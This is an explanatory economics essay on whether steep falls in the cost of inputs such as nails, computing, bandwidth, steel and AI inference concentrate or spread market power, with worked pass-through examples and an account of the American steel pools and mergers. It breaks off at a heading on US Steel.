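# How earlier collapses in the cost of general-purpose inputs changed who held market power

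## The question, and how market power is measured

A general-purpose input is something that many industries buy and use to make many different products. Steel, electric power, computing, internet bandwidth, and nails and screws are examples. Each became many times cheaper over some period in the last two and a half centuries, and was then used in almost everything people made. Such a fall in cost changes the position of the firms that make the input, the firms that buy it and the firms that sell things alongside it. The question is whether falls like these concentrate economic power or spread it.

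People now ask this mostly because of artificial intelligence. AI companies sell inference, which means running a trained model to produce text, code or other output, and they usually price it per token (a word or part of a word). Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, put the price of a million input tokens at $60 when OpenAI began selling access to its GPT-3 model in June 2020, and at $0.10 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025. That is a 600-fold fall in under five years, and the cheaper model is much better. But Du found no steady decline in the prices of the most expensive models.

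*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that owning large general-purpose models will not bring lasting profit, because the business is becoming something like a utility. *The Graded Kilobyte* (2026) predicts that buyers will trade inference by grade and meter, as they trade electricity, and that consumers will gain most. The Economist's *How Artificial Intelligence could create first solo unicorn* describes the hope that AI will make starting a business cheap enough for almost anyone, but doubts that the new founders will escape the technology giants.

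Others are as sure of the opposite. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, draws on the history of railroads in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) to warn that a crash would let the dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, see a risk that the market for models will tip toward a few suppliers. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, predict larger firms and more concentrated industries across the economy. *AI and the Economy* (2026) is more cautious and finds both tendencies present at once.

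These forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different firms. *The Graded Kilobyte* is about companies that sell inference, while Brynjolfsson and Hitzig are writing about companies that will use AI. Model makers could earn thin margins while a handful of retailers or banks use their cheap models to take over whole industries.

### Makers, users and owners of what stays scarce

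Nails show the difference between the makers of an input and its users. *The Price of Nails since 1695* (Sichel, 2021) describes how cheap nails made a new kind of house possible in nineteenth-century America. The older post-and-beam method used few nails, while the "balloon frame", a light skeleton of sawn studs, used many and became practical only once nails were cheap enough. The makers here are the nail factories, and the users are the builders and the firms that made furniture, boxes and other wooden goods.

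The remaining group owns complements, which are things people use with the input and which become more valuable when it gets cheaper. Sawn lumber was a complement to nails, and so was land to build on. Owning a complement pays best when nobody can quickly supply more of it. If any sawmill can double its output in a season, cheap nails lead to more lumber at much the same price. But a town has only so many lots near its railroad station, so their owners are more likely to keep the gain.

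Power in one group also affects the others. Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, model AI as an input that firms buy from abroad, and ask how the sellers' market power affects prices and industry structure among the buyers. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig look at how the buyers are organized. In their example, a café chain leaves decisions to local managers because only they know the neighborhood. Once AI can record that knowledge and send it to headquarters, a main reason for local control weakens, and it makes more sense to run more cafés centrally. They also discuss conditions that would still favor local control. Each of the five historical cases needs separate answers for makers, users and owners of scarce complements, and those answers may differ.

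### What market power is

Market power is a seller's ability to hold its price above its marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit, without losing its customers. The usual measure is the markup, price divided by marginal cost. A firm that spends $8 on an extra unit and sells it for $10 has a markup of 1.25.

Fixed costs, which do not vary with output, make markups easy to misread. If a firm spends $100 million writing a program and one cent on each copy, then sells a billion copies at 11 cents each, its markup is 11 but its profit is zero. Computing, bandwidth and AI all have roughly this cost structure, so a high markup in those industries is weak evidence of high profit. Fixed costs also help determine the number of firms. Efficient scale is the smallest output at which a plant or firm reaches roughly its lowest cost per unit. If that output is a fifth of market demand, the market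 has room for about five efficient producers.

Marginal cost is also hard to observe because firms do not report it, so economists have to infer it from accounts. In a well-known estimate by Jan De Loecker and colleagues, the average American markup rose from 1.21 in 1980 to 1.61. *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), a study of the AI supply chain, cites that estimate along with the economist Chad Syverson's warning that markups inferred from accounts rest on strong assumptions.

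Commoditization is the process by which rival sellers' products become interchangeable, so that buyers choose by price. It normally reduces market power, because a seller who charges more than the others loses the sale. Switching costs, meaning what customers lose by moving to another supplier, can prevent this, as can an agreement among rivals not to undercut each other. In *The Graded Kilobyte*, which applies the argument to AI, the commodity is a grade of output that several models can supply. The paper assumes that the models themselves will still differ in strengths and prices, because otherwise there would be little point in grading them.

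### Measuring concentration

Concentration is how much of a market's sales the largest firms make. The simplest measure is the four-firm share: add up the percentage shares of the four biggest sellers. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI, uses every firm. Square each firm's percentage share and add the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A market with one seller scores 100², or 10,000. A market with a great many tiny sellers scores close to zero.

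In an invented market, five firms have shares of 66, 10, 10, 7 and 7 percent, and the index is 4,356 + 100 + 100 + 49 + 49 = 4,654. In a second invented market, six firms have shares of 33, 20, 15, 12, 10 and 10 percent, and the index is 1,089 + 400 + 225 + 144 + 100 + 100 = 2,058. The four-firm shares are fairly close, at 93 and 80 percent, but the first index is more than twice the second because squaring gives large firms extra weight. The 66 percent firm alone contributes 4,356 points. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, about 2.1 in the first market and 4.9 in the second.

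American regulators use the index to judge mergers. The US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* defines a market between 1,000 and 1,800 points as moderately concentrated and one above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Regulators presume that a merger adding more than 100 points in a highly concentrated market will increase market power. When two firms merge, the index rises by twice the product of their shares. In ProMarket's (2024) example, a merger between firms with shares of 15 and 10 percent raises the index from 1,800 to 2,100.

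The two invented markets resemble the real market for AI inference. Du reports that the index for that market fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, while OpenAI's share dropped from 65 to 34 percent and the four-firm share from about 95 to 81 percent. The market is still highly concentrated under the current threshold. Du labels the 2026 figure "moderately concentrated" based on a threshold of 2,500, which regulators have since lowered.

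How one defines the market matters at least as much as the arithmetic. Akimitsu gets an index of only 1,149 for AI models in July 2026, based on usage on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many model makers. Its customers are presumably more willing than most to switch, so the figure probably understates concentration in the whole market. When Akimitsu groups model developers by country instead, the index for the first seven months of 2026 is about 5,539, because nearly all of them are American or Chinese. The definition matters in ordinary industries too. Akimitsu cites work by Esteban Rossi-Hansberg and colleagues, who found that concentration in the United States rose nationally but fell locally between 1990 and 2014. For example, when a national chain opens a store in a town with one shop, the chain's national share rises, but the town's shoppers have two stores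 to choose from instead of one.

Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2024), in *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*, found that large businesses took a growing share of American production throughout the past century. The rise was stronger in manufacturing and mining before the 1970s, and in services, retail and wholesale after that. An industry that became more concentrated after its main input got cheap may therefore only have been following the general trend.

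### Why concentration, prices and control come apart

Concentration can rise while prices fall. Suppose the six firms in the second invented market all sell at $10 and have a marginal cost of $8. The largest builds a plant that makes a unit for $4 and cuts its price to $8. One rival leaves the market, the others match the price and earn no margin, and the shares settle at 66, 10, 10, 7 and 7. The index has more than doubled, and buyers pay a fifth less. The leader's markup has risen from 1.25 to 2, so it has more market power even though its customers are better off.

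That cannot be seen from the index alone. If a rival could open an equally good plant within a year, the leader might have to sell at close to $4 to keep its customers, and it would have very little market power despite the same score of 4,654. This is why the economist Carl Shapiro, whom Akimitsu also cites, holds that one has to ask why concentration rose. It may have risen because efficient firms won more customers. Pass-through, the share of the leader's saving that reaches buyers as a lower price, is a separate problem.

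Control is different again. It is the ability to decide who may use an input and on what terms, including by refusing supply, and a supplier with very small sales can have it. Akimitsu's example is gallium, a metal that some chips require. China produces about 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, and the metal makes up a negligible part of what a chip costs. The effect of its price on the cost of a chip follows from a standard result:

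∂ ln C / ∂ ln p = θ

Here C is the cost of the product, p is the price of the input, and θ is the input's share of the product's cost. A 1 percent rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by θ percent. If gallium were a thousandth of the cost of a chip (an invented figure), doubling its price would add about 0.1 percent to the chip's cost, so a supplier that could only raise its price would have almost no power over chipmakers.

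Refusing to sell is different, because a chipmaker that cannot get the gallium it needs cannot make the chip at any price. China put gallium under export licensing in 2023 and banned its export to the United States in 2024, after which the price outside China rose sharply. In principle, this kind of control lasts only until other countries build their own refineries, which they could do because aluminum ores, which yield gallium as a trace byproduct, are common.

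### How far prices fell

The prices of the five inputs fell by very different amounts. The table gives figures for nails, computing and bandwidth, and the steel and electricity prices appear in the accounts of those industries.

| Input | Period | Fall in price | Average fall per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nails | late 1700s to mid-1900s | about 10-fold, after inflation | about 1.5% | Sichel |
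| Computing | 1850 to 2006 | about 7 trillion-fold, after inflation | about 17% | Nordhaus |
| Bandwidth (US internet transit) | 1998 to 2015 | about 1,900-fold, in dollars of the day | about 36% | DrPeering |

The nail figure is the most trustworthy of the three because nails have changed so little. Sichel built the series from sources including the log books of Greenwich Hospital in England, Philadelphia wholesale prices and US government statistics. Real nail prices stopped falling around the middle of the twentieth century and have risen since, partly because materials cost more and partly because American makers moved to specialty nails.

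Computing is harder to price, since nobody in 1850 wanted what a modern computer does. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, compared machines by how fast they did standard tasks, starting from a person with pencil and paper and changing the tasks as machines improved. By 2006 the improvement was between 2 trillion-fold and 73 trillion-fold, depending on the measure. In 2006 dollars, the cost of a fixed amount of computation fell only 18-fold in roughly ninety years, from about $458 by hand to about $26 on the typical machine of the 1940s, and then fell by a factor of well over a hundred billion in about sixty years. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, found that the cost kept falling rapidly after that, though more slowly since the mid-2010s.

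The bandwidth row tracks internet transit, the service by which one network pays another to carry its traffic to the rest of the internet. DrPeering's *A Business Case for Peering in 2010* lists a monthly price of $1,200 for each megabit per second in 1998 and $0.63 in 2015. These figures are less reliable than those in the other two rows because contracts are often confidential and the last few years in the series are partly projections. According to DrPeering's *What are the historical transit pricing trends?*, the engineers who arrange these connections have always argued heatedly over the data, but prices have clearly fallen. Boudreau (2026), in *IP Transit Pricing in 2026*, found carriers in the most competitive cities selling large connections for as little as $0.03 per megabit in the second quarter of 2026. Prices across major cities had fallen 17 percent a year since 2023.

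## Who keeps the saving when a cost falls

The long declines in the prices of nails, computing and bandwidth show that buyers received much of what the makers saved. But a firm that halves its production cost can also leave its price alone and keep the difference. Its choice depends mostly on whether its rivals have the same low cost.

### A worked example

Suppose buyers would take 100 units of a product if it were free, and one fewer for each dollar added to the price, so that Q = 100 − P. Each unit costs $60 to make until a new process cuts the cost to $30. For now, assume the plant costs nothing.

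If many firms compete and all of them get the process, the price falls from $60 to $30 and sales rise from 40 units to 70. Economists measure the benefit to buyers by their surplus, which is the most they would have paid minus what they did pay. The most eager buyer would have paid almost $100 and the last buyer only the asking price, so the surplus is a triangle with an area of half of (100 − price) × units sold. This surplus grows from $800 to $2,450. Sellers earn nothing above their costs before or after, so buyers get the whole saving.

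A monopolist facing the same buyers earns the most by charging a price halfway between its cost and $100. Its price therefore falls from $80 to $65, and its profit rises from $400 to $1,225. It cuts the price because each extra sale now earns it more. It stops at $65 because a lower price would also apply to the units it can sell anyway. Buyers' surplus rises from $200 to $612.50, so the monopolist passes on half of the fall in cost but keeps two-thirds of the total gain.

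Now suppose only one firm has the new process, while its rivals still spend $60 a unit. The firm would like to charge $65, but its customers would switch to rivals. It charges $60, or a penny less, and makes all 40 sales, earning $30 on each and $1,200 in total. Buyers gain almost nothing until rivals learn the process and the price drops toward $30.

| Who has the new process | Price | Buyers' surplus | Sellers' profit |
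|---|---|---|---|
| Many competing firms | $60 → $30 | $800 → $2,450 | $0 → $0 |
| A monopolist | $80 → $65 | $200 → $612.50 | $400 → $1,225 |
| One firm, with rivals still at $60 | $60 → $60 | $800 → $800 | $0 → $1,200 |

The general-purpose inputs became many times cheaper, not just half as expensive, and this changes the result for the firm whose process no one else has. If its cost fell to $10 a unit, its most profitable price would be $55 even without any competition. That is below its rivals' unit cost, so they would have to close, and buyers would gain a little before anyone had copied the process. In this market, that happens once the firm's cost drops below $20.

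### Pass-through

Pass-through is 100 percent in the first row of the table, 50 percent in the second and zero in the third. These round numbers partly come from assuming that a firm can make any quantity at the same cost per unit. Weyl and Fabinger (2012), in *Pass-through as an Economic Tool*, set out formulas that do not need this assumption. In a competitive market,

pass-through = 1 / (1 + d/s)

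Here d is the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1 percent. The elasticity of supply, s, is the percentage by which output rises when the price sellers receive rises by 1 percent.

Suppose the cost of a unit falls by a dollar in a competitive market. If the price also fell by a dollar, buyers would want more, but sellers would earn the same margin as before and have no reason to make more. The price therefore falls by less than a dollar, which leaves sellers enough extra margin to produce what buyers want. How much less depends on the elasticities of demand and supply. If the elasticity is 1 for demand and 3 for supply, buyers get 75 percent of the saving. If the elasticity of supply is only one-third, they get 25 percent. Supply is usually inelastic because something is scarce, such as rich ore or a good site. The owner of the scarce thing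 can then keep most of the saving even though no seller has market power.

The formula for a monopolist has another term:

pass-through = 1 / (1 + (d − 1)/s + k)

The number k depends on how the demand curve bends. For a straight line, k is 1. If the cost per unit is also constant, s is infinite, the middle term vanishes and pass-through is one half, as in the example. If demand instead has an elasticity of 2 at every price, k is −½, and the monopolist always charges twice its cost. When its cost falls from $60 to $30, its price falls from $120 to $60, which is double the saving. A monopolist therefore need not pass on half of a saving when demand is not a straight line. *Cost pass-through* (2014), a review by RBB Economics for Britain's Office of Fair Trading, found little research that had estimated the true shape of demand.

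Markets with a few firms usually fall in between. If four firms share the example market and each chooses its output while taking the others' as given, the price falls from $68 to $44, a pass-through of 80 percent. Ritz (2023), in *Does competition increase pass-through?*, shows that the link between more competition and higher pass-through depends on constant marginal costs. When marginal costs rise even modestly with output, more intense competition lowers pass-through in the normal case, where pass-through is below 100 percent.

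How much of a saving firms pass on to customers depends heavily on whether one firm or the whole industry gets it. In a perfectly competitive market, a saving that only one firm gets has no effect on the price. RBB Economics found some empirical support for the broader prediction that firms pass on a smaller share of a saving that their rivals don't share. It found few studies of how that share changes with competition, so there is little evidence on that part of the theory.

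Makers of general-purpose inputs mostly sell to other firms, and each firm in the chain decides how much of a saving to pass on, so the share that reaches final buyers is the product of the firms' pass-through rates. Suppose a monopolist makes the input and sells it to another monopolist, which turns each unit into one finished product at no further cost and faces the demand in the example. When the input's cost falls from $60 to $30, its price falls from $80 to $65, and the price of the finished product falls only from $90 to $82.50. Each firm passes on half of the saving it receives, so final buyers get a quarter of the original saving. If the two firms merged, buyers would pay less both before and after the cost fell, with the final price falling from $80 to $65.

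### Fixed costs and price wars

The example changes once firms have to pay for their plants. Suppose the new process needs a plant that costs $500 a year however much it makes, and that two firms each build one. If both charge $50, they split sales of 50 units, and each earns $500 over its marginal cost, exactly enough to cover the plant. But if one of them drops its price to $49, it takes the whole market and earns $969 over its marginal cost. The other then has to cut its price to $48, and the cuts continue until the price reaches the marginal cost of $30. At that price, neither firm earns anything toward its plant, so each loses $500 a year.

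Economists call this Bertrand competition. Narayanan and Kapur, in *Up the Stack*, argue that it will squeeze the companies that sell AI inference. Bertrand competition requires fairly strict conditions: the products must be interchangeable, buyers must be able to switch freely, and each firm must have enough capacity to serve everyone. If each plant could make only 20 units, the two firms together would sell 40 at $60 and both would make money. Price wars are therefore more likely after a building boom than before it.

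A firm that foresaw the price war would not build the second plant. The first firm would then be the only one using the new process, and it would sell at $60 and earn $700 a year after paying for its plant. So a process with a high fixed cost and a low marginal cost can leave a market with a single producer, even if the process is not secret. But firms often build at the same time, each hoping that the others will hold back. Once they have built the plants, that money is spent, and selling at any price above $30 is better than not selling.

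Firms in this position can merge, as American steelmakers did after years of price wars. A single owner of both plants in the example would earn $1,200 before fixed costs. The firms can also collude by agreeing to stay at $60 and take $600 each. But either firm could break the agreement, charge $59 and earn $1,189 until the other noticed.

Other remedies make customers less willing to switch to a rival. A firm can differentiate its product so that some buyers prefer it even at a higher price. Narayanan and Kapur's example is Apple, which avoids competing on measurable things like processor speed and sells ease of use instead. A firm can also raise switching costs. If leaving a supplier costs a customer $5 a unit, that supplier can charge up to $5 more per unit than its rivals without losing the sale.

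A firm that owns a complement can let the price of the input fall and earn its money on the complement instead. When the price in the example drops from $60 to $30, sales rise by three-quarters, and so does demand for anything that people use one-for-one with the product. Narayanan and Kapur describe how IBM moved into services as computer hardware became a commodity.

The remaining possibility is that a firm fails. This does not always help the surviving firms, because the bankrupt firm's plant may still work, and a new owner who buys it cheaply can make a profit at prices that ruined the firm that built it.

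### Why imitators and owners of complements often do better than inventors

In the example, the firm with the new process earns $1,200 a year until the process spreads, which takes longer the harder the process is to copy. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, explains that knowledge is hard to keep private because using it in production reveals at least part of it, and employees take it with them when they change jobs. It is also hard to sell, because buyers cannot judge what information is worth until they have it, and by then they no longer need to pay. Patents help, but Arrow thought no law could fully protect something so intangible.

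In a 1986 paper, the economist David Teece examined who profits from an innovation when the innovator does not. His revised version, *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, begins with the CAT scanner, which the British company EMI developed and brought to the United States in 1973. Within six years EMI had lost its lead in the market, and within eight it had left the business. The scanner was more complicated than most hospital equipment, and hospitals needed training and repairs that EMI was not set up to provide. General Electric and Technicare already sold and serviced medical machines, and they could take EMI's scanner apart and copy its main features. The collapse of the scanner business forced EMI to sell itself to another company in 1979, the same year that EMI's Godfrey Hounsfield shared the Nobel Prize for the invention.

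Teece attributes such cases to how easy the invention is to copy, whether the industry has settled on a standard design, and who owns the other things needed to sell it. While designs are still changing, an imitator may come up with the version that becomes standard. Once there is a standard design, firms compete on price, and access to low-cost factories, distributors and repair services matters more. Teece calls these complementary assets. If they are generic, like the equipment for making running shoes, an inventor can rent them from many suppliers and give up little of the profit. If they are specialized, their owners can demand a large share of it.

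The worked example shows how large that share can be. Suppose every maker has copied the new process, but only one distributor can reach the buyers. Competition among the makers brings their price down to $30, and the distributor resells at $65. Its profit rises from $400 to $1,225, and the makers get nothing. Buyers save only $15 a unit, even though each unit now costs $30 less to make. Teece thinks complete control of this kind is rare, and that when it lasts, a government is usually involved, for example by closing its market to foreign firms.

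His argument also covers inventors who do well. In petrochemicals, process patents are fairly easy to enforce and a company can keep the makeup of its catalysts secret, so firms can earn money by licensing their processes without owning the plants. Strong protection also gives an inventor time to build or buy whatever else it needs.

Teece chose his cases to illustrate the theory, so they can't be used to estimate how often inventors lose. They also concern single products, whereas a general-purpose input is used in hundreds. In *Profiting from innovation in the digital economy* (2018), Teece reconsidered the theory for general-purpose technologies and concluded that their pioneers can typically keep only a tiny fraction of the value they create.

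*Profiting from enabling technologies?* (Gambardella, Heaton and colleagues, 2021) gives several reasons why the inventor of a general-purpose technology can struggle to profit from it. The inventor can patent only the uses it foresees, and it has to watch for copying in many industries at once. A version that works everywhere may suit no customer especially well. A laser meant for both drilling and dermatology, for example, tends to be less suited to either than a laser built for one of them. The inventor would also need complementary assets in every industry that adopts the technology. Echelon, a Silicon Valley company, launched a networking system in 1990 that could connect almost any kind of automated equipment. Tens of millions of devices came to use its standards, but Echelon lacked the assets to sell in so many industries, and another company bought it in 2018 for $45 million.

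### How much innovators keep

In a 2004 working paper, the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators across the whole American economy kept about 2.2 percent of the total value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Nearly all the rest went to buyers through lower prices. His 2005 paper, *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, extended the work to major industries and again found that innovators kept a minuscule share.

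Nordhaus compared productivity growth in American business outside farming with the profits firms earned from it. If innovators kept most of their savings, profits should rise strongly when productivity does. He found that they rose only a little, which implied that innovators at first kept about 7 percent of the gain. He then assumed that competition reduced the remaining profit by about a fifth each year.

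By a rough calculation, these figures imply that the innovator keeps about 2 percent of the saving. Suppose an innovation saves society $100 a year forever. At a discount rate of 9 percent, that saving is worth about $1,111 today. The innovator's profit starts at $7 a year and shrinks by a fifth each year, so it is worth only about $24, or 2.2 percent of the saving. At a discount rate of 4 percent, the innovator's share would be 1.2 percent, because more of the saving's value would come from the distant future, when the innovator earns almost nothing.

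The estimate has several weaknesses. The rate at which profits wear away is a judgment rather than a measurement. Economy-wide totals also hide profits that one firm takes from another. If a new process lets a firm win $1 billion of profit from its competitors, total profit does not change, and the innovator seems to have gained nothing. The method treats productivity growth as the work of American innovators, though some of it came from foreign inventions and government research.

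The 2.2 percent figure is an average, and a few innovators kept far more. The data stop in 2001, before the most profitable years of the large technology companies and before much of the rise in markups that Jan De Loecker and colleagues estimated. The share today could well be several times higher, which would still be small.

The figure also does not show who received the other 98 percent. Some of it may have gone to landowners or to workers with scarce skills, whose incomes do not count as profit. A few owners of scarce complements could therefore gain a great deal even where innovators keep 2 percent.

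## Steel: large plants led to mergers, small plants to new entrants

Steel is iron with a small, controlled amount of carbon. Before the 1860s, ironworks could make it only in small batches, and it cost too much for rails or beams. Railroads laid wrought iron rails instead, which workers made by stirring molten pig iron, the brittle metal from a blast furnace, until most of the carbon burned off.

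The English inventor Henry Bessemer found a faster way to make steel. In his converter, as Time explains, a blast of air passes through molten pig iron and turns the impurities into slag and gas. The reaction keeps the metal hot without added fuel, and a converter can make several tons of steel in well under an hour. The first American steel rails made to regular order came from the Cambria Iron Company of Johnstown, Pennsylvania, in August 1867 (Swank, *First U.S. Bessemer Steel Rails*). American steel output rose from 20,000 long tons that year to 533,000 in 1876 (FRED, *Steel Ingots and Castings Production for United States*). Steel rails lasted much longer than iron ones. American mills rolled their last iron rails in 1884, and by then, according to American Heritage, steel rails cost a third of what iron rails had cost in the 1860s.

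The average price of a ton of steel rails fell from $92.91 in 1870 to $67.50 in 1880 and $31.75 in 1890, and was $32.29 in 1900, according to Berglund (1907), in *The United States Steel Corporation*. These prices are in dollars of the day, and most other prices also fell over those thirty years, so the real fall was smaller than the two-thirds they suggest. A tariff also kept American rails more expensive than they would have been without it. Head (1994), in *Infant Industry Protection in the Steel Rail Industry*, simulated free trade and concluded that the tariff hurt rail users in both the short and long run, even though American mills learned a great deal from the extra practice it gave them.

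### What made steel cheap, and how big a steelmaker had to be

Berglund traced the fall in cost to better ore and better equipment. In 1870 most American ore came from Pennsylvania and other eastern states. Mines then opened near Lake Superior, where the ore was richer and cheaper to dig, and ships carried it cheaply across the Great Lakes. The cost of a ton of ore delivered to the furnace fell from about $4.60 in 1880 to less than $3.00 in 1900. At a typical Pennsylvania plant, daily output of pig iron rose 63 percent between 1890 and 1899, and the cost of a ton fell 34 percent. Steelworks produced 37 tons per employee in 1880 and 60 tons in 1890.

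This equipment was expensive. Between 1880 and 1900 the number of active blast furnaces in the United States fell from 341 to 224, while the capital invested in them rose from $90 million to $148 million, so the capital per furnace grew to about two and a half times its earlier level. A furnace that made 500 tons a day needed roughly $1 million to build, start and keep running. Its iron cost 40 to 50 percent less to make than iron from the average furnace of the early 1880s, though that older furnace had cost only $250,000 to $300,000.

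A steel company needed converters and rolling mills as well as a furnace, and by the late 1890s it also needed its own ore and coal if it wanted to sell outside its region. A steel official told Berglund that a company with $40 million or $50 million of capital would be as efficient as one ten times its size. That was a huge sum then, and it kept most people out of the business. But it was small compared with the industry, so a good number of companies could operate at an efficient size.

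The other new method, the open-hearth furnace, was slower. It kept a shallow pool of metal hot for hours, and the steel was usually better. It also affected market power by widening the choice of ore. The Bessemer converters that Americans used could not remove phosphorus, so they needed ore with no more than about 0.06 percent phosphorus, and nearly all such ore came from the Lake Superior region. An open-hearth furnace with an alkaline lining could remove phosphorus, so its owner could use Alabama ores, which contained 0.1 to 1 percent. Open-hearth output grew from 3.4 million tons in 1900 to 9.0 million in 1905, while Bessemer output grew from 6.7 million to 10.9 million.

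### Carnegie and the rail pool

Andrew Carnegie's company in Pittsburgh gained more from the new scale than any other. Lamoreaux, in *The Competitive Behavior of Small Versus Large Firms*, describes its policy of "hard driving", which meant forcing air into the blast furnaces with powerful engines so that they made more iron each day. When a plant has expensive machinery, its average cost per ton falls as output rises. Suppose a works spends $1 million a year regardless of output, plus $15 for each ton. Its average cost is $25 a ton at 100,000 tons a year and $20 at 200,000. At a price of $22, a works making 200,000 tons earns a profit, while a rival with the same costs making 100,000 tons loses $3 on each.

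Carnegie's allotment in the American rail pool rose from 13.5 percent in 1888, when it was already the largest of any member, to 53.5 percent by 1897. A pool is an agreement among rival firms to fix prices or divide output without merging. American rail makers formed theirs in 1887 with fifteen members, of which only six remained by 1897. Each member had the right to a fixed percentage of the trade and paid a fine of $1.50 to $2.50 on every ton it made beyond that. Berglund says that in iron and steel pools generally, these percentages reflected the capacity and advantages of each member's plant.

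These allotments give a rough measure of concentration. Since no member had more than 13.5 percent in 1888, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index within the pool was at most 1,350. The 1897 allotments give an index of 3,435. Both figures leave out firms outside the pool, including the large Illinois Steel Company, which did not join because its state had laws against pools. Still, rail making became far more concentrated between 1888 and 1897, while the price of rails was falling and before the great mergers.

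The pool could hold a price when it stayed together. Lamoreaux found that its price changes were precise even in the depression that followed the panic of 1893. The pool cut its price in steps, took at most two months to reach each new price, and then held that price for at least six months. The price behaved very differently after the pool broke up in February 1897.

| Time | Price of a ton of rails | State of the pool |
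|---|---|---|
| Early 1890s | $30 | In force |
| After the panic of 1893 | Lowered in steps to $22 | In force |
| From 1895, for at least 16 months | $28 | In force |
| December 1898 | $17 | Broken up |
| December 1899 | $35 | Re-formed that year, during a boom |
| November 1900 | $26 | In force, during a mild slump |
| April 1901 to 1907 | $28 | In force, with US Steel as its largest member |

The low price of 1898 was partly due to falling costs. Berglund quotes an estimate that the cost of making Bessemer steel ingots halved between 1887 and 1898. Rail buyers got little of that saving while the pool kept the price at $28, and a large part of it once the pool was gone.

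### Why other steelmakers ended up merging

Most steel pools were much weaker than the rail pool. Lamoreaux attributes this partly to the goods that large steelmakers sold. A standard rail or a steel billet (a bar that other mills roll into finished products) was the same whoever made it, so the lowest quote set the price for everyone. Large firms also had high fixed costs because they used more machinery than small firms and made their own pig iron and steel instead of buying them. A firm that bought its iron could stop buying when orders stopped, but a firm that owned a blast furnace still had to pay for the furnace.

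Three makers of iron beams explained the consequences in an 1888 letter defending collusion. They wrote that no one would take orders at a price that did not cover materials and labor, but that competition was fiercest when the price covered those and only part of the fixed costs, such as rent, interest and salaries. Every manufacturer was then trying to reduce an unavoidable loss. They were describing from experience the kind of price war in the last section's worked example.

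A price war also required spare capacity. Tinplate and wire nails had expanded unusually fast in the early 1890s, and some mills were already running below capacity when the depression hit. Firms could bear this while prices were high, but when demand fell, each cut its price to fill its mills, and the others followed. The leading firms were fairly evenly matched, so none gave way quickly. Even when a firm failed, its mill seldom stayed shut. The tinplate makers tried several times to organize but never got even a brief respite from price cutting, and the wire-nail pool collapsed in late 1896 after little more than a year.

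Berglund describes how both members and outsiders undermined the billet makers' pool. In 1896 the pool fixed a price of $21.50 and a fine of $2 a ton for excess output. Firms outside the pool undercut the price. Some members sold more than the agreement allowed, and the larger ones avoided its limits by rolling their billets into finished goods, which it did not cover. The steel plate makers' pool raised its price from $1.30 per hundred pounds in February 1899 to $3.00 in August, which attracted new competitors. When demand weakened the next year, the price fell to $1.05 and several mills went out of business.

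According to Lamoreaux, manufacturers turned to merger after pools failed. Bittlingmayer (1984), in *Did Antitrust Policy Cause the Great Merger Wave?*, gives more weight to the law. Congress passed the Sherman Antitrust Act in 1890, and between 1897 and 1899 the courts made clear that it prohibited price-fixing. The government did not challenge a merger of competitors until 1904. Firms that had preferred loose agreements therefore had a reason to merge, and mergers between 1898 and 1902 involved perhaps half of American manufacturing capacity.

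Both accounts probably explain part of what happened. The rail pool broke up the month before the first of those rulings, and tinplate makers had failed to organize long before it, so the rulings caused neither failure. Steelmakers also kept colluding afterward. They re-formed the rail pool in 1899, and Berglund reported in 1907 that tacit understandings on price worked nearly as well as formal pools. But the rulings made pools riskier just as owners were looking for something more reliable, which left merger as the safer choice. Bittlingmayer does not rule out that something like US Steel would have appeared without the antitrust laws.

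### Small firms that kept their prices

Some much smaller firms came through the same depression without a pool or a merger. Lamoreaux's best examples are the tinplate "dipperies", which bought steel sheets and coated them with tin or a mixture of tin and lead. Between January 1896 and July 1897, the price of common tinplate fell 17 percent, while branded tinplate fell only 4 percent in New York and branded roofing plate fell 1 percent. Two of the best-known makers, John Hamilton & Company and N. & G. Taylor, did not cut their prices. Roofers trusted these brands, and a leaking roof costs far more than a box of good plate.

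Brands mattered less in pig iron, because the buyers were ironworks and knew what they were getting, but brands still had some effect. The price of a standard foundry grade fell from a little over $15 a ton in June 1892 to a little under $14 a year later, but a few makers still sold at $15 in December. Well-known firms had little interest in a pool. When the chairman of an eastern association of pig-iron makers proposed one during the depression, only one major firm supported it.

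Most small firms did worse. Lamoreaux sampled 26 blast-furnace businesses listed in 1880 and found that 12 were still independent after 10 years and only 2 at the turn of the century. Of the 38 dipperies that entered the industry between 1890 and 1896, 20 had disappeared by 1898. Their failures reduced supply, which helped the firms with strong brands hold their prices.

In December 1898 more than forty tinplate makers merged into the American Tin Plate Company, which had about 90 percent of the market. Lamoreaux reports that its policies destroyed most of the remaining dipperies by denying them the steel sheets they needed. A good brand had protected them against cheaper rivals, but it did not help when they could not buy sheets. N. & G. Taylor survived because it had enough money to start making its own sheets, and later its own steel.

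The new company also raised prices. A hundred-pound box of tinplate sold for $2.70 at the mill just before the merger and $3.00 shortly after. The average price was $3.55 in February 1899 and $4.84 by the end of the year. Demand was booming everywhere, so Berglund compared New York prices with the price of English tinplate there before duty. The gap had been 20 to 35 cents a box in the last seven months of 1898. It widened to 60 cents at the merger and to $1.30 two months later. The tariff made this possible by keeping English tinplate out.

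### The formation of US Steel

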